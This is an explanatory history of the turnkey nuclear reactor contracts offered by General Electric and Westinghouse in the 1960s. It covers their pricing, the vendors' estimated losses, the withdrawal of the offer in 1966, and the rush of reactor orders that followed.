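# Turnkey reactor contracts and the nuclear ordering boom of the 1960s

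## How American utilities bought power plants before the first turnkey reactors

In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a nuclear power station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for the Jersey Central Power and Light Company, at a fixed price of about $132 per kilowatt and without federal subsidy. This was a turnkey contract, in which one company designs, builds, licenses and tests the whole plant, then hands it over ready to run. Westinghouse, the other leading American reactor maker, offered similar terms. The two firms sold about a dozen plants this way, at a loss that later estimates put near a billion dollars. General Electric announced the end of such sales in June 1966, and Westinghouse stopped at about the same time. Utilities still bought around fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967, most of them without a fixed price and many far larger than any reactor then running. Montgomery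 and Quirk (1978) found in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* that the plants without a fixed price came into service six to eight years later at two to three times the turnkey prices.

The industry did not usually sell whole power stations at a fixed price. Knowing what utilities were buying and how they normally paid for it helps explain why some took the offer and so many others followed.

### Reactors and the cost of a kilowatt-hour

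A nuclear power station, like a coal-fired one, uses heat to turn water into steam, which drives a turbine connected to a generator. The heat comes from fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. Each split releases neutrons that can split more nuclei, and slow neutrons do this more readily than fast ones. A light water reactor uses ordinary water both to slow the neutrons and to carry heat away from the fuel. (Ordinary water is called "light" to distinguish it from heavy water, which is rich in a heavier form of hydrogen.) Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope these reactors split. Their fuel needs about 3 percent, so government plants first had to enrich the uranium.

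There are two types of light water reactor, and each grew out of one company's early work. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of American nuclear regulation, traces the pressurized water reactor to Westinghouse's work on the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. High pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling, and this hot water heats a separate loop that produces steam to drive the turbine. General Electric's boiling water reactor has a single loop, in which water boils around the fuel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. This design needs less equipment, but it exposes the turbine to steam from the reactor core. General Electric relied on government experiments showing that this steam would not seriously contaminate the turbine. Two smaller vendors, Babcock and Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, also built pressurized water reactors.

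Engineers rate a station by its capacity, the electrical power it can deliver, in megawatts. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts. A 500-megawatt station running at full power for one hour delivers 500,000 kilowatt-hours, the unit used to bill customers. Dividing the construction cost by the capacity gives the capital cost per kilowatt, which lets a buyer compare plants of different sizes. A 500-megawatt plant that costs $90 million to build costs $180 per kilowatt.

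Nuclear plants cost more to build than coal plants and less to fuel. To weigh one against the other, a utility had to spread the construction cost over the electricity that the plant would produce. Suppose that interest, dividends, taxes and depreciation together come to 12 percent of the plant's cost each year, and that the plant delivers the equivalent of 7,000 hours at full power out of the 8,760 in a year. Both figures are assumptions, picked for easy arithmetic. The capital share of the cost is then:

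$180 × 0.12 ÷ 7,000 hours ≈ 0.31 cents per kilowatt-hour

On the same assumptions, a plant at $130 per kilowatt comes to 0.22 cents per kilowatt-hour. The extra $50 per kilowatt therefore pays for itself only if it saves about 0.09 cents in fuel per kilowatt-hour.

The hours a plant runs matter as much as its price. If the $180 plant runs for only 3,500 hours, its capital share doubles to 0.62 cents. Idle time raises the cost of coal power less, because an idle plant burns no coal. Vendors and utilities therefore expected reactors to supply the base load, the minimum demand a system must meet around the clock. In that role, reactors would compete with the largest and most efficient coal units.

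### Who built a power station, and who paid

A utility ordinarily bought the parts of a plant separately. A reactor vendor provided the nuclear steam supply system, which consisted of the reactor, its pressure vessel, the pumps and pipes, and the safety and control equipment. The utility ordered the turbine and generator separately, though often from the same firm, since General Electric and Westinghouse were the only American turbine generator manufacturers left by the early 1960s. An architect-engineering firm designed the rest of the plant, including the foundations, electrical equipment and buildings. According to *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), most utilities hired a company such as Bechtel or Stone & Webster to manage construction, while a few, including Duke and the Tennessee Valley Authority, managed it themselves.

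Under this arrangement, the utility carried the risk of cost increases, such as those caused by rising wages or changes a regulator asked for. Montgomery and Quirk argue that this made sense. A builder who quotes a fixed price for every plant has to add a premium to cover overruns, but a regulated utility has little reason to pay that premium because it can recover overruns from its customers. They say this is why turnkey contracts had been rare among American utilities.

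Rate regulation allowed utilities to recover their costs. Investor-owned companies held about three-quarters of the country's generating capacity in 1967, typically with a monopoly over their territory, and state commissions set the rates they could charge. Those rates had to cover operating expenses, including fuel, and a set return on the rate base, the capital the company had invested in its plant. For example, if a commission allowed a 7 percent return, a new $90 million station would add $6.3 million a year to the company's permitted earnings. The company also recovered the money it spent on coal, but earned no return on it.

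A utility's owners had some reason to prefer a plant that was expensive to build and cheap to fuel, even if its electricity cost slightly more overall. Montgomery and Quirk count this among the attractions of nuclear power. The incentive does little to explain the boom's timing, because it also existed throughout the 1950s, when most utilities did not order reactors. According to Montgomery and Quirk, it was outweighed in those years by doubts about construction costs and about whether large reactors would work at all.

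The managers who had these doubts were cautious and had a good record to protect. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year since early in the century, doubling roughly every ten years, and the industry had met it at falling cost by gradually improving conventional stations. The country had more than 800 separate power systems, but Walker reckons that only the seventy largest had the money and the market for a very large plant. Smaller ones could take a share in one.

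### Federal permission and federal insurance

A utility that wanted a reactor also needed permission from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was eager to see reactors built. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies, made the AEC responsible for both promoting the new industry and protecting the public from its hazards. The AEC also produced the country's nuclear weapons and owned the enriched uranium. Until Congress changed the law in 1964, utilities could only borrow that uranium.

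Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these duties proved incompatible inside a single agency. In 1964, only 339 of the AEC's roughly 7,000 staff worked on regulation. In 1967, its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, estimated that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on it.

Licensing took two steps. The utility first applied for a construction permit, with a preliminary design and an analysis of its hazards. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, both reviewed the application. At this stage the AEC required "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site without undue risk to the public, but not a finished design. The two applications that utilities filed in 1963 took eight and thirteen months. Once construction was far enough along to settle the design,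 the utility applied for an operating license, which it needed before it could load fuel and begin testing.

This procedure let construction start while safety questions were still open, so the AEC could demand changes to a half-built plant. The utility would pay for those changes under an ordinary contract, but a fixed-price turnkey contract would make the vendor pay.

The AEC's two duties had already conflicted in 1956, when a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was far less familiar than the light water reactor. The ACRS reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners still voted three to one to grant the permit, but added the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted in favor, explained that waiting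 for reasonable assurance might delay a very important program. Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the ACRS to review every reactor application and publish its findings.

Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, which was far more than they offered any other industry but too little for a serious accident. General Electric told Congress that without federal coverage it would stop work on the Dresden station, then under construction near Chicago. Westinghouse testified that it could not risk its finances on a relatively small project. The Price-Anderson Act, which President Eisenhower signed on September 2, 1957, added $500 million of government coverage. It also limited the total liability for any one accident to the private and federal coverage combined, then $560 million (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*).

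Walker and Wellock write that Senator Clinton Anderson picked the figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a blank check. It was not based on an estimate of likely damage. The value of the cap is very uncertain. The estimates that Gillespie and colleagues collect range from about $14 billion to $233 billion in 2010 dollars, over differing periods. Executives asking for protection had an obvious motive to exaggerate their need for it. But both leading vendors said under questioning that they would not continue without it, and Congress did not test that claim.

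### Why orders had stalled by 1962

From 1955 the AEC's Power Reactor Demonstration Program helped utilities build mostly small reactors of several types, mainly by paying for research and waiving charges for the use of fuel. By 1962 the light water reactor had emerged as the most promising type, though it was not cheap.

Early nuclear plants were at a disadvantage because they were small. A power station of any size needs a site, foundations and a control room, so the capital cost per kilowatt tends to fall as capacity rises. According to Montgomery and Quirk, a light water reactor might compete with coal at 200 to 400 megawatts and above. Dresden had a capacity of about 180 megawatts. At the end of 1962, the United States had three nuclear units in commercial service, with a combined capacity of 640 megawatts.

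Larger reactors promised a lower cost per kilowatt, but nobody had built one, and the first buyer would risk both failure and cost overruns. Utilities declined to buy them, and the AEC at first showed no interest in subsidizing plants of that size. Reactor orders fell from five in 1955 to none in 1960 and one in 1961.

The AEC was more optimistic in public, reporting to President Kennedy in November 1962 that light water reactors were "on the threshold" of competing with conventional plants where fuel was most expensive. Walker finds little evidence for the claim and notes that Seaborg had persuaded Kennedy to request the report to help rally support for nuclear power. Walker and Wellock judge that the fourteen reactors then running or under construction were still far from competitive.

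Funding from Congress revived orders. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, set aside $20 million of the agency's funds to support large light water reactors. In August 1962 the AEC invited proposals for plants of at least 400 megawatts and offered research and design work worth up to a tenth of the cost.

Westinghouse made the next two sales. In December 1962 the Connecticut Yankee Atomic Power Company, a consortium of utilities, ordered a 550-megawatt reactor, more than twice the size of any in operation. A month later Southern California Edison announced a 375-megawatt plant at San Onofre, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. San Onofre fell short of the 400-megawatt minimum, and historians disagree about which round of the subsidy program it belonged to. Montgomery and Quirk class both contracts as turnkey sales, while Walker calls Oyster Creek the first.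 The two plants differ more clearly from later ones in their funding, because they were the last light water reactors that the AEC helped to pay for.

Even with that help, the buyers paid around $180 per kilowatt, against $110 to $160 for a coal plant. On the assumptions used earlier, 12 percent a year and 7,000 hours, the gap of $20 to $70 adds between 0.03 and 0.12 cents to each kilowatt-hour, which savings on fuel had to offset. New England and California were among the places where conventional fuel cost most, so the savings there should have been unusually large, but neither plant looked likely to match the cost of a conventional one in its region. To sell a large reactor on price alone, without federal money, a vendor would have to quote a price within the range for coal plants.

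## What General Electric and Westinghouse sold, and what it cost them

In 1963 General Electric quoted a price in that range. Its last reactor order, in 1961, was for a plant at Bodega Bay on the northern California coast, and public opposition was threatening that project. Westinghouse had just sold two large plants. The two companies bid against each other, and against suppliers of conventional plants, to build a station for Jersey Central. *Time* magazine reported in July 1963 that they were "knocking heads" over the contract, which was "almost a must" for General Electric.

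### The Oyster Creek contract

General Electric won the contract with a fixed price of $66 million for a 515-megawatt station. Walker writes that the company expected to lose money on it but hoped to attract more buyers by showing that a reactor could undercut a conventional plant. The usual figure of $132 per kilowatt matches a capacity of 500 megawatts; at 515 megawatts, the price was $128 per kilowatt. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, a popular history, gives the capacity as 650 megawatts, which would lower the price to about $102 per kilowatt.

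For this money General Electric had to deliver a complete station, and it also took on the work of obtaining the permits and licenses. Montgomery and Quirk write that the usual turnkey terms required the builder to do whatever the regulators demanded until the plant had passed its tests and entered commercial service.

Jersey Central still had to pay interest on the money tied up during construction and buy fuel, though General Electric also guaranteed the fuel price in a separate contract. Such guarantees covered up to twelve years of operation. The think tank AIER (2026) describes turnkey offers as performance guarantees, but Montgomery and Quirk say they guaranteed only the capital cost. A builder on a fixed price therefore had some reason to choose equipment that was cheap to buy, even if it was expensive to run.

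Jersey Central reported a much higher cost for the plant, $89.9 million, to the Federal Power Commission, which collected standardized accounts from utilities. That is $163 per kilowatt, based on the 550 megawatts listed when the plant opened. Interest could account for most of the $24 million difference, which is about 27 percent of the total, so the higher figure does not show that General Electric raised its price. Montgomery and Quirk cite an AEC estimate that interest made up roughly 17 percent of a nuclear plant's cost, and say the share later rose to nearly 30 percent as plants took longer to finish.

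Oyster Creek was also late, entering service in December 1969, more than two years behind schedule. Resources, a policy magazine, reported soon afterward that the delay had cost both sides money. The utility paid carrying charges on an idle plant, while General Electric had to deal with problems such as cracked welds in the pressure vessel, the steel tank that holds the reactor core.

The AEC put no money into building the plant, but Resources noted that the government may have subsidized it indirectly through the terms of its uranium leases and the price it charged for enrichment.

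In early 1964 Jersey Central published its reasons for buying the reactor. It had compared the reactor with a coal plant on the same site and a coal plant beside a mine in western Pennsylvania, and expected the reactor to have lower annual costs than either. It expected the reactor's electricity to cost less than 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour over the plant's life. At $132 per kilowatt, and on the earlier assumptions of 12 percent a year and 7,000 hours, capital accounts for about 0.23 cents of that, which leaves 0.17 cents for fuel and operation. The president of Jersey Central's parent company told Seaborg that it was no longer economic to build fossil-fuel plants on the Eastern seaboard. Seaborg told President Johnson that Oyster Creek was an "economic breakthrough".

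The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked Philip Sporn, a former president of American Electric Power, to evaluate the decision to build Oyster Creek, and he answered that the plant was not a major breakthrough. He thought the price reflected unusually fierce competition between two vendors, and that General Electric had extrapolated it from smaller plants. He also found the projections of the plant's lifetime costs too optimistic. In August 1964 he told *Electrical World*, a trade magazine, that competition might lead a manufacturer to accept more uncertainty about its costs than "might be tolerable repeatedly".

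Sporn's warning is valuable evidence because he gave it before anyone could know the outcome. He was right about the vendors' costs. In 1970 *Resources* reported that manufacturers had acknowledged "price shading", meaning they had quoted low prices to open up the market.

### General Electric's price list

By September 1964 General Electric was publicly quoting prices for plants of other sizes. *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024) gives two of these prices from a company news release: $45.6 million for a 300-megawatt plant ($152 per kilowatt) and $103 million for a 1,000-megawatt plant ($103 per kilowatt).

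One way to describe how price changes with size is a power law, in which the price is proportional to the capacity raised to some exponent *b*:

price = *a* × capacity<sup>*b*</sup>

Dividing one price by the other removes the constant *a* and leaves the exponent:

*b* = ln(103 ÷ 45.6) ÷ ln(1,000 ÷ 300) = 0.815 ÷ 1.204 ≈ 0.68

An exponent of 0.68 means that a plant twice as large costs only 60 percent more, so the price per kilowatt falls by 20 percent with each doubling in size. If the exponent were 1, the plant would cost twice as much.

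Any two prices will fit a curve of this kind, but the Oyster Creek contract provides a third to check it against. The formula gives $65.7 million for 515 megawatts, almost exactly what Jersey Central had agreed to pay. This suggests that, nine months after the sale, General Electric was offering the Oyster Creek price, adjusted for size, to all customers and no longer as a concession to one.

The exponent is right only if the saving from size continues up to 1,000 megawatts and large reactors bring no new expenses. Nobody had tested either assumption. The reactors then running had capacities of about 200 megawatts or less, so even the smallest plant in this comparison was an extrapolation. A modest error in the exponent would also have been expensive. If the 300-megawatt price was right but the true exponent was 0.85, a 1,000-megawatt plant would have cost about $127 million, or $24 million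 more than General Electric was asking.

General Electric also said electricity would cost 0.52 cents per kilowatt-hour from the smaller plant and 0.38 cents from the larger. Under the assumptions used for Oyster Creek, the lower capital cost explains only 0.08 cents of this 0.14-cent difference. The company must have either applied a higher annual capital charge or also expected fuel and operating costs to fall with plant size.

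Wise traces General Electric's confidence to its experience with other machines. Its first turbine generator had a capacity of 5 megawatts, and by the 1960s it was making units of 500 megawatts or more that produced far cheaper electricity. The company also relied on the learning curve. Shipbuilders in the Second World War had found that each time they doubled the number of ships built of one type, the cost of the next fell by perhaps 10 to 20 percent, as workers and engineers made many small improvements.

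But in 1903 and again in 1919, larger turbines had developed problems that smaller ones did not have. Wise calls these "dislocations of scale" and argues that General Electric neglected them when it priced its reactors. Savings from scale and savings from learning also conflict, because builders learn most by repeating a design, and a vendor that keeps selling larger plants has less to repeat.

### The turnkey plants

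Historians give different counts of the turnkey plants. Montgomery and Quirk follow a 1976 study by Mooz, which lists thirteen. The table below shows them with the estimated losses, in millions of dollars. The "modeled cost" is an estimate of what each plant cost to build.

| Plant | Vendor | Ordered | Utility's reported cost | Modeled cost | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oyster Creek | General Electric | 1963 | 91 | 170 | 79 |
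| Dresden 2 and 3 | General Electric | 1965, 1966 | 230 | 413 | 183 |
| Millstone 1 | General Electric | 1965 | 97 | 182 | 85 |
| Quad Cities 1 and 2 | General Electric | 1966 | 250 | 448 | 198 |
| Monticello | General Electric | 1966 | 105 | 168 | 63 |
| **General Electric total** | | | **773** | **1,381** | **608** |
| Connecticut Yankee | Westinghouse | 1962 | 92 | 149 | 57 |
| San Onofre 1 | Westinghouse | 1963 | 97 | 131 | 34 |
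| Ginna | Westinghouse | 1965 | 83 | 161 | 78 |
| Robinson 2 | Westinghouse | 1966 | 78 | 179 | 101 |
| Point Beach 1 and 2 | Westinghouse | 1966, 1967 | 128 | 329 | 201 |
| **Westinghouse total** | | | **478** | **949** | **471** |
| **Both vendors** | | | **1,251** | **2,330** | **1,079** |

Three plants account for much of the disagreement over how many turnkey plants were sold. Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre had AEC support and came before Oyster Creek, so counts that start with Oyster Creek leave them out. Indian Point 2, near New York City, is on the AEC's list of turnkey plants but not on Mooz's. Walker counts twelve sales. Removing the two subsidized plants from Mooz's list of thirteen and adding Indian Point 2 also gives twelve. Adding Indian Point 2 without removing any plants gives fourteen. Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear writer, takes the same total from a 2016 cost database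 by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, although their fourteen may not be the same plants. A government list from the 1970s has twenty-five, mostly because it includes small development reactors from before 1962.

Browns Ferry, the pair of 1,065-megawatt reactors that the Tennessee Valley Authority bought from General Electric in 1966, probably does not belong on the list of turnkey plants, although Wise calls it a turnkey sale. Neither Mooz nor the much longer government list includes it, and Montgomery and Quirk do not mark it as turnkey in their cost tables. The Authority normally managed its own construction, and its estimate for the first unit rose from $116 per kilowatt in January 1967 to $227 in January 1975, which a fixed price should have prevented. General Electric did guarantee the price of fuel for Browns Ferry, which may have caused the confusion.

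### How much the vendors lost

Neither company published its losses plant by plant. Montgomery and Quirk took the modeled costs in the table from a 1974 AEC study, which used CONCEPT, a computer model developed by the engineering firm United Engineers. They subtracted what the utilities reported paying and called the difference the vendors' loss. By these figures, the utilities paid little more than half of what the plants cost. Mooz had also corresponded with executives of both companies, whose letters indicated a combined loss of around $1 billion.

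Montgomery and Quirk call the plant-by-plant losses "at best, educated guesses", partly because United Engineers' earlier estimates for the AEC had not been very accurate. The model shows Westinghouse losing a combined $91 million on San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee, but a Westinghouse executive told Mooz that San Onofre had come in on time and under budget with a good profit, and that Connecticut Yankee had made a modest profit.

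If the executive was right, San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee cost at least a third less than the model's figure. The billion-dollar loss estimate depends heavily on the model. Reducing every modeled cost in the table by a third would shrink the combined loss to roughly $300 million, though that correction is probably too large, because these two plants were the earliest of the thirteen and avoided some of the later rise in wages.

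Another weakness of the subtraction is that it uses the utility's reported cost in place of the vendor's income. For Oyster Creek, the table uses $91 million, but General Electric's price was $66 million. General Electric lost $104 million on the plant if the modeled cost of $170 million excludes interest, or about $75 million if it includes interest at 17 percent. Reported costs also vary between sources. The table lists Dresden 2 and 3 at $230 million, but their owner reported $196 million to the Federal Power Commission.

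Devanney repeats a much lower estimate for Oyster Creek, citing Daniel Ford, a critic of nuclear power, for the claim that the plant cost General Electric as much as $90 million. That figure may really be the utility's cost, including interest, because it is so close to the $89.9 million that Jersey Central reported.

Walker says only that the losses ran into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and the evidence doesn't firmly support anything more specific. General Electric earned $329 million in 1970, so a loss of $608 million would equal nearly two years of profit at that rate, though the company would have spread it over several years. One of its officials said it would take "a long time to restore to the treasury" what the nuclear business had taken out.

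### Why they sold below cost

General Electric's simplest motive was to catch up with Westinghouse. Wise presents the turnkey program as its answer to Westinghouse's two subsidized sales. He adds that Fred Borch, who became chief executive in 1963, had decided it was time for reactors to make a profit. General Electric was also losing money on computers and aircraft engines. It could give up computers without much embarrassment, as it did in 1970, but giving up reactors would have been more embarrassing because electric power was its main business and it had publicly called the atom the future of power.

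Most utilities were content with coal in 1963, so they were not asking for reactors. Those that might buy one wanted protection from the risk. George Stathakis, who ran marketing for General Electric's reactor department, said that some wanted a single company to take the main responsibility for construction and finance because the technology was new. A fixed price met that wish, and competition with coal helped keep the price low. Coal companies cut their prices when utilities considered reactors, and Invention & Technology says that some utilities asked for reactor bids only to bargain with their coal suppliers.

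Mooz believed, according to Montgomery and Quirk, that General Electric's engineers expected a small loss on Oyster Creek but thought that if they could build two more such plants, they would learn enough to break even on the three. Westinghouse then had to match the price.

By a rough calculation, this plan could absorb only a small loss. If costs fell by 20 percent with each doubling of output, the top of the range that shipbuilders had seen, the second plant would cost 80 percent as much as the first and the third about 70 percent, for an average of 83 percent across the three. At $66 million each, General Electric would break even on three plants if the first cost about $79 million, a loss of $13 million on Oyster Creek. If costs fell by only 10 percent with each doubling, the company could afford to lose about $6 million. The model's estimate of Oyster Creek's cost is $170 million, so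 General Electric seems to have planned for a loss but greatly underestimated its size.

Others describe the turnkey plants as loss leaders, sold below cost to win profitable sales later. Invention & Technology takes this view, saying that General Electric accepted the prospect of overruns to lead the industry if demand appeared. Montgomery and Quirk agree that the contracts had this effect, "whether intended or not", but prefer to see them as demonstration projects funded by the vendors. Utilities would not buy large reactors until someone had shown that they worked, and the vendors stood to gain most from showing it. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both predict an early loss followed by profitable sales. They differ mainly on whether later buyers were persuaded by the low price or by seeing large plants built successfully.

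In its annual report issued in 1967, General Electric said it had made its earlier commitments "to win customer acceptance" of nuclear technology. The company had a reason to present a loss to its shareholders as an investment, but the statement agrees with what *Time* had reported in 1963, before the company had any losses to excuse.

Fuel was another possible source of later profit. Devanney argues that the vendors accepted losses on plants to secure lucrative fuel contracts, but he cites no company document for this. His claim is consistent with Walker's report that by 1967 the four companies that made light water reactors had captured almost all the business of making fuel for reactors above 100 megawatts. However, guaranteeing fuel prices was also risky. General Electric bought uranium in advance to cover its guarantees, but Westinghouse mostly did not, and its fuel contracts later caused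 it well-known trouble.

General Electric's pay system for managers may have made the risk easier to take. Wise cites three of the company's consultants, who wrote in 1987 that department managers' bonuses depended only on the previous year's results. Many people in the company considered it foolhardy to stay in one job for more than three years. Oyster Creek took six years from order to operation, so a manager who won such a contract could expect to move on before its full cost appeared. Wise does not connect this system to any particular bid, and it applied across the company, including its profitable businesses.

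### Doubts inside General Electric

Three senior General Electric men criticized the program, but their criticism is recorded mainly in interviews and papers from long afterward. The most important of them was Karl Cohen, a physical chemist and the company's leading nuclear expert. According to Wise, Cohen advised the company in 1963 to go slowly and solve the problems of each size of reactor before selling the next. If so, management had a clear warning before it signed the Oyster Creek contract. But Wise's cited sources for Cohen are a 1986 interview and a 1992 conference paper. In the paper, Cohen wrote that early comparisons with fossil fuel had rested "more on faith than on fact".

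In a 1984 interview, Charlie Elston, an experienced turbine engineer, said the turbine business had learned to move slowly enough to benefit from experience. He blamed Borch and other executives who had come from household appliances and believed that the company with the largest volume would have the lowest costs. Elston worked on turbines, not reactors, and was judging another department's decision some twenty years later.

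Jim Young, who had once run the company's nuclear business, said in an oral history recorded in July 1977 that the company had not let reactors mature before taking new steps, and that "the whole industry allowed the technology to move too fast". His admission is somewhat more credible because it reflects badly on his own work, but he was speaking in hindsight, after the industry's troubles had become obvious.

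These accounts agree, and Cohen may well have given the warning he remembered. But Sporn's 1964 remarks are stronger evidence of what General Electric's managers knew when they set the price.

### The withdrawal of June 1966

General Electric announced in June 1966 that it would stop selling turnkey plants. Westinghouse stopped at about the same time but did not formally announce it until 1971. It may have withdrawn less abruptly, since Montgomery and Quirk list one more Westinghouse turnkey order, for Point Beach 2, in 1967.

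A common explanation for the end of the turnkey offer is that the vendors foresaw the losses. AIER says only that losses ended the program. According to Mooz, both companies learned during construction that costs would far exceed their estimates, and they withdrew the offer.

Westinghouse gave Mooz four reasons for its overruns: a jump in labor costs, falling productivity, more expensive licensing and the rise of the environmental movement. It said that labor costs had risen by about 5 percent a year before 1967 and by 30 percent a year from then on. Montgomery and Quirk argue that all four causes became important only after the vendors had stopped offering turnkey contracts. They also find no evidence that the vendors knew more about these trends than the utilities did.

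The licensing records in the same study support them. Utilities applied for construction permits for six of the thirteen turnkey plants during 1966, and the quickest approval took six months, so none of the six could have been approved before about July. The application for Point Beach 2 followed the next year. More than half of the estimated loss therefore came from plants on which full construction had not begun when General Electric made its announcement. At the end of 1965, only three nuclear units in the country were in the main phase of construction.

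Westinghouse had particularly little bad news to act on. Its executive later claimed a profit on only two turnkey projects, San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee, and they were the furthest along.

In its annual report for 1966, General Electric wrote that construction costs had "risen very sharply" above the levels it had assumed for most of its turnkey projects, and it warned of "further losses" on the orders it still had to fill. Westinghouse, by contrast, dated the jump in labor costs from 1967. Montgomery and Quirk's claim that the pressure on costs came later does not fit well with General Electric's report, or with their own remark that the capital cost of coal plants was rising by 15 percent or more a year by the end of the turnkey era.

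But the report came out in 1967, at least six months after the withdrawal, and General Electric may have known more by then than it did in June. The explanation given was also convenient for the company, since it was rising costs in general and not the company's own estimates. The general index of construction prices rose by only 1.2 percent in 1967.

The evidence partly supports the common explanation. General Electric expected some loss from the start, and by mid-1966 it could probably see that the loss would be larger than planned. There is no good evidence that it foresaw a loss anywhere near $600 million, or that Westinghouse foresaw a loss at all.

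By that time General Electric also had less need for the turnkey offer. It had sold seven turnkey plants, more than twice the number Mooz says it needed to break even. Utilities were ready to buy on ordinary terms, and most reactor orders announced in 1966 came after June, largely without a fixed price. Montgomery and Quirk interpret the withdrawal as a return to the industry's normal practice, in which the utility bears the cost risk.

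Devanney blames the regulators instead. He argues that a vendor can offer a fixed price only if the rules don't change, and that by 1968 the AEC had shown it would change its safety requirements whenever it wished. That risk was real, but General Electric had stopped offering turnkey contracts in 1966. Devanney also says that vendors went on selling coal plants at fixed prices, but Montgomery and Quirk say that turnkey contracts had always been rare among American utilities.

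General Electric stopped offering turnkey contracts at home but was still offering them to foreign buyers in 1978. Both General Electric and Westinghouse continued to sell nuclear fuel at home at guaranteed prices.

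## The ordering rush of 1966–67 and the jump in reactor size

Reactor sales kept rising after General Electric ended its turnkey offer. American utilities ordered 21 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, together twice as many as in the previous eleven years. The table below gives the yearly orders that Montgomery and Quirk compiled. The turnkey column uses Mooz's list of thirteen plants but leaves out Connecticut Yankee, which dates from December 1962.

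| Year | Reactors ordered | Of these, turnkey | Units in commercial service at year-end | Capacity in service (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 780 |
| 1964 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 830 |
| 1965 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 902 |
| 1966 | 21 | 6 | 10 | 992 |
| 1967 | 31 | 1 | 9 | 1,004 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 2,007 |
| 1969 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 3,267 |
| **Total** | **87** | **12** | | |

Only seven of the 52 orders in 1966 and 1967 were for turnkey plants. Utilities bore the cost risk for the other 45.

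Other counts differ by a few units, too few to affect the overall picture. Walker has 20 orders in 1966 and 17 in 1968, while Montgomery and Quirk's own text gives 20 in 1966 and 30 in 1967. Timing explains part of the disagreement. Utilities often announced a plant before choosing a reactor, so the announcement and the order could fall in different years. They announced two units in 1964, a year with no orders, then 23 in 1966 and 27 in 1967. Cancellations also cause confusion. One list of plants includes Turkey Point 4, in Florida, twice, under 1965 as canceled and again under 1967.

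### Orders and operating experience

At the end of 1967, the nine nuclear units in commercial service had a combined capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, slightly less than that of a single reactor on order for Browns Ferry. The number of units had fallen since 1966 because more small early reactors had closed than new ones had opened. *Resources* counted 16 operable plants with 2,800 megawatts in October 1967, probably because it included plants still in testing, such as San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee. Even by that count, the plants under construction had four times the capacity of the operable plants, and utilities had ordered reactors for another 39 plants with eleven times the operable capacity.

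Utilities ordered 87 reactors between the start of 1963 and December 1969, when Oyster Creek entered service. From the time Oyster Creek was ordered until it opened, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them rated at 800 to 1,100 megawatts. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that utilities had ordered 70,000 megawatts before the first full-scale commercial reactors of both types were running.

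Utilities that ordered reactors in 1966 and 1967 could not learn from the first turnkey plants how reliably a large reactor would run. They also knew little about what one would cost under an ordinary contract, which had no fixed price. Construction of plants ordered this way began at least a year after the utilities announced them, because the AEC had to grant permits first. Most of the boom's orders therefore came before builders had substantial experience with such plants.

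The reactors on order were also much larger than those in service:

| Year | Largest unit in commercial service (MW) | Large unit ordered that year (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 265 | 550 (Connecticut Yankee) | 2.1 |
| 1963 | 265 | 610 (Nine Mile Point) | 2.3 |
| 1965 | 265 | 873 (Indian Point 2) | 3.3 |
| 1966 | 265 | 1,065 (Browns Ferry) | 4.0 |
| 1967 | 265 | about 1,100 | 4.2 |
| 1968 | 575 | 1,124 (Sequoyah) | 2.0 |

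The figures for orders are approximate because ratings changed during construction and another order in the same year may have been slightly larger. For example, the Federal Power Commission later rated Indian Point 2 at 1,013 megawatts. Walker puts the limit of operating experience at about 200 megawatts, which would make the jump in 1966 more than fivefold. On either figure, the gap between the reactors being ordered and those already operating was widest in 1966 and 1967, when utilities were ordering the most reactors. It narrowed in 1968 only because Connecticut Yankee had entered service.

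### Why engineers expected large reactors to work

Utilities had decades of evidence that larger power stations produced cheaper electricity. They had cut their costs mainly by building bigger plants and using hotter, higher-pressure steam, which produced more electricity from each ton of fuel. New base-load fossil-fuel stations more than doubled in size during the 1950s.

From the early 1950s, manufacturers sold larger plants without waiting for experience with the previous size. Walker calls this "design by extrapolation". Engineers scaled up the parts of an existing plant, using stronger materials and computer-assisted design, and allowed large margins for error. The method seemed to work well for coal plants, and the same companies applied it to reactors, increasing their designs from 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000. General Electric had already included the expected savings from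 larger reactors in its price list.

Much of a nuclear plant was conventional equipment, so some of the experience with coal carried over. But even the conventional parts could be unfamiliar at this scale. A light water reactor needs a larger, slower turbine generator than a coal plant of the same capacity. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, the turbine generator weighed about 5,000 tons and was 220 feet long.

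The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worried about the size of the jump. It said the vendors had made a "far greater extrapolation in capacity" than anyone had made in one step with conventional plants. Experience with coal plants had been the main reason for confidence in large reactors, but by the late 1960s it also gave some reason for doubt, because the largest coal units were performing worse than their owners had hoped. One utility executive complained that his huge new machines did not run like the old ones.

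Size also caused trouble in the factories. Babcock and Wilcox made reactor pressure vessels for itself and the other vendors, and in 1969 its vessel plant suffered a long and almost total breakdown. *Resources* presents this as an example of how hard it was to adopt a new technology when the plants were so many and so large. A survey in *Electrical World* in March 1970 listed late delivery of pressure vessels as a cause of delay at 21 plants.

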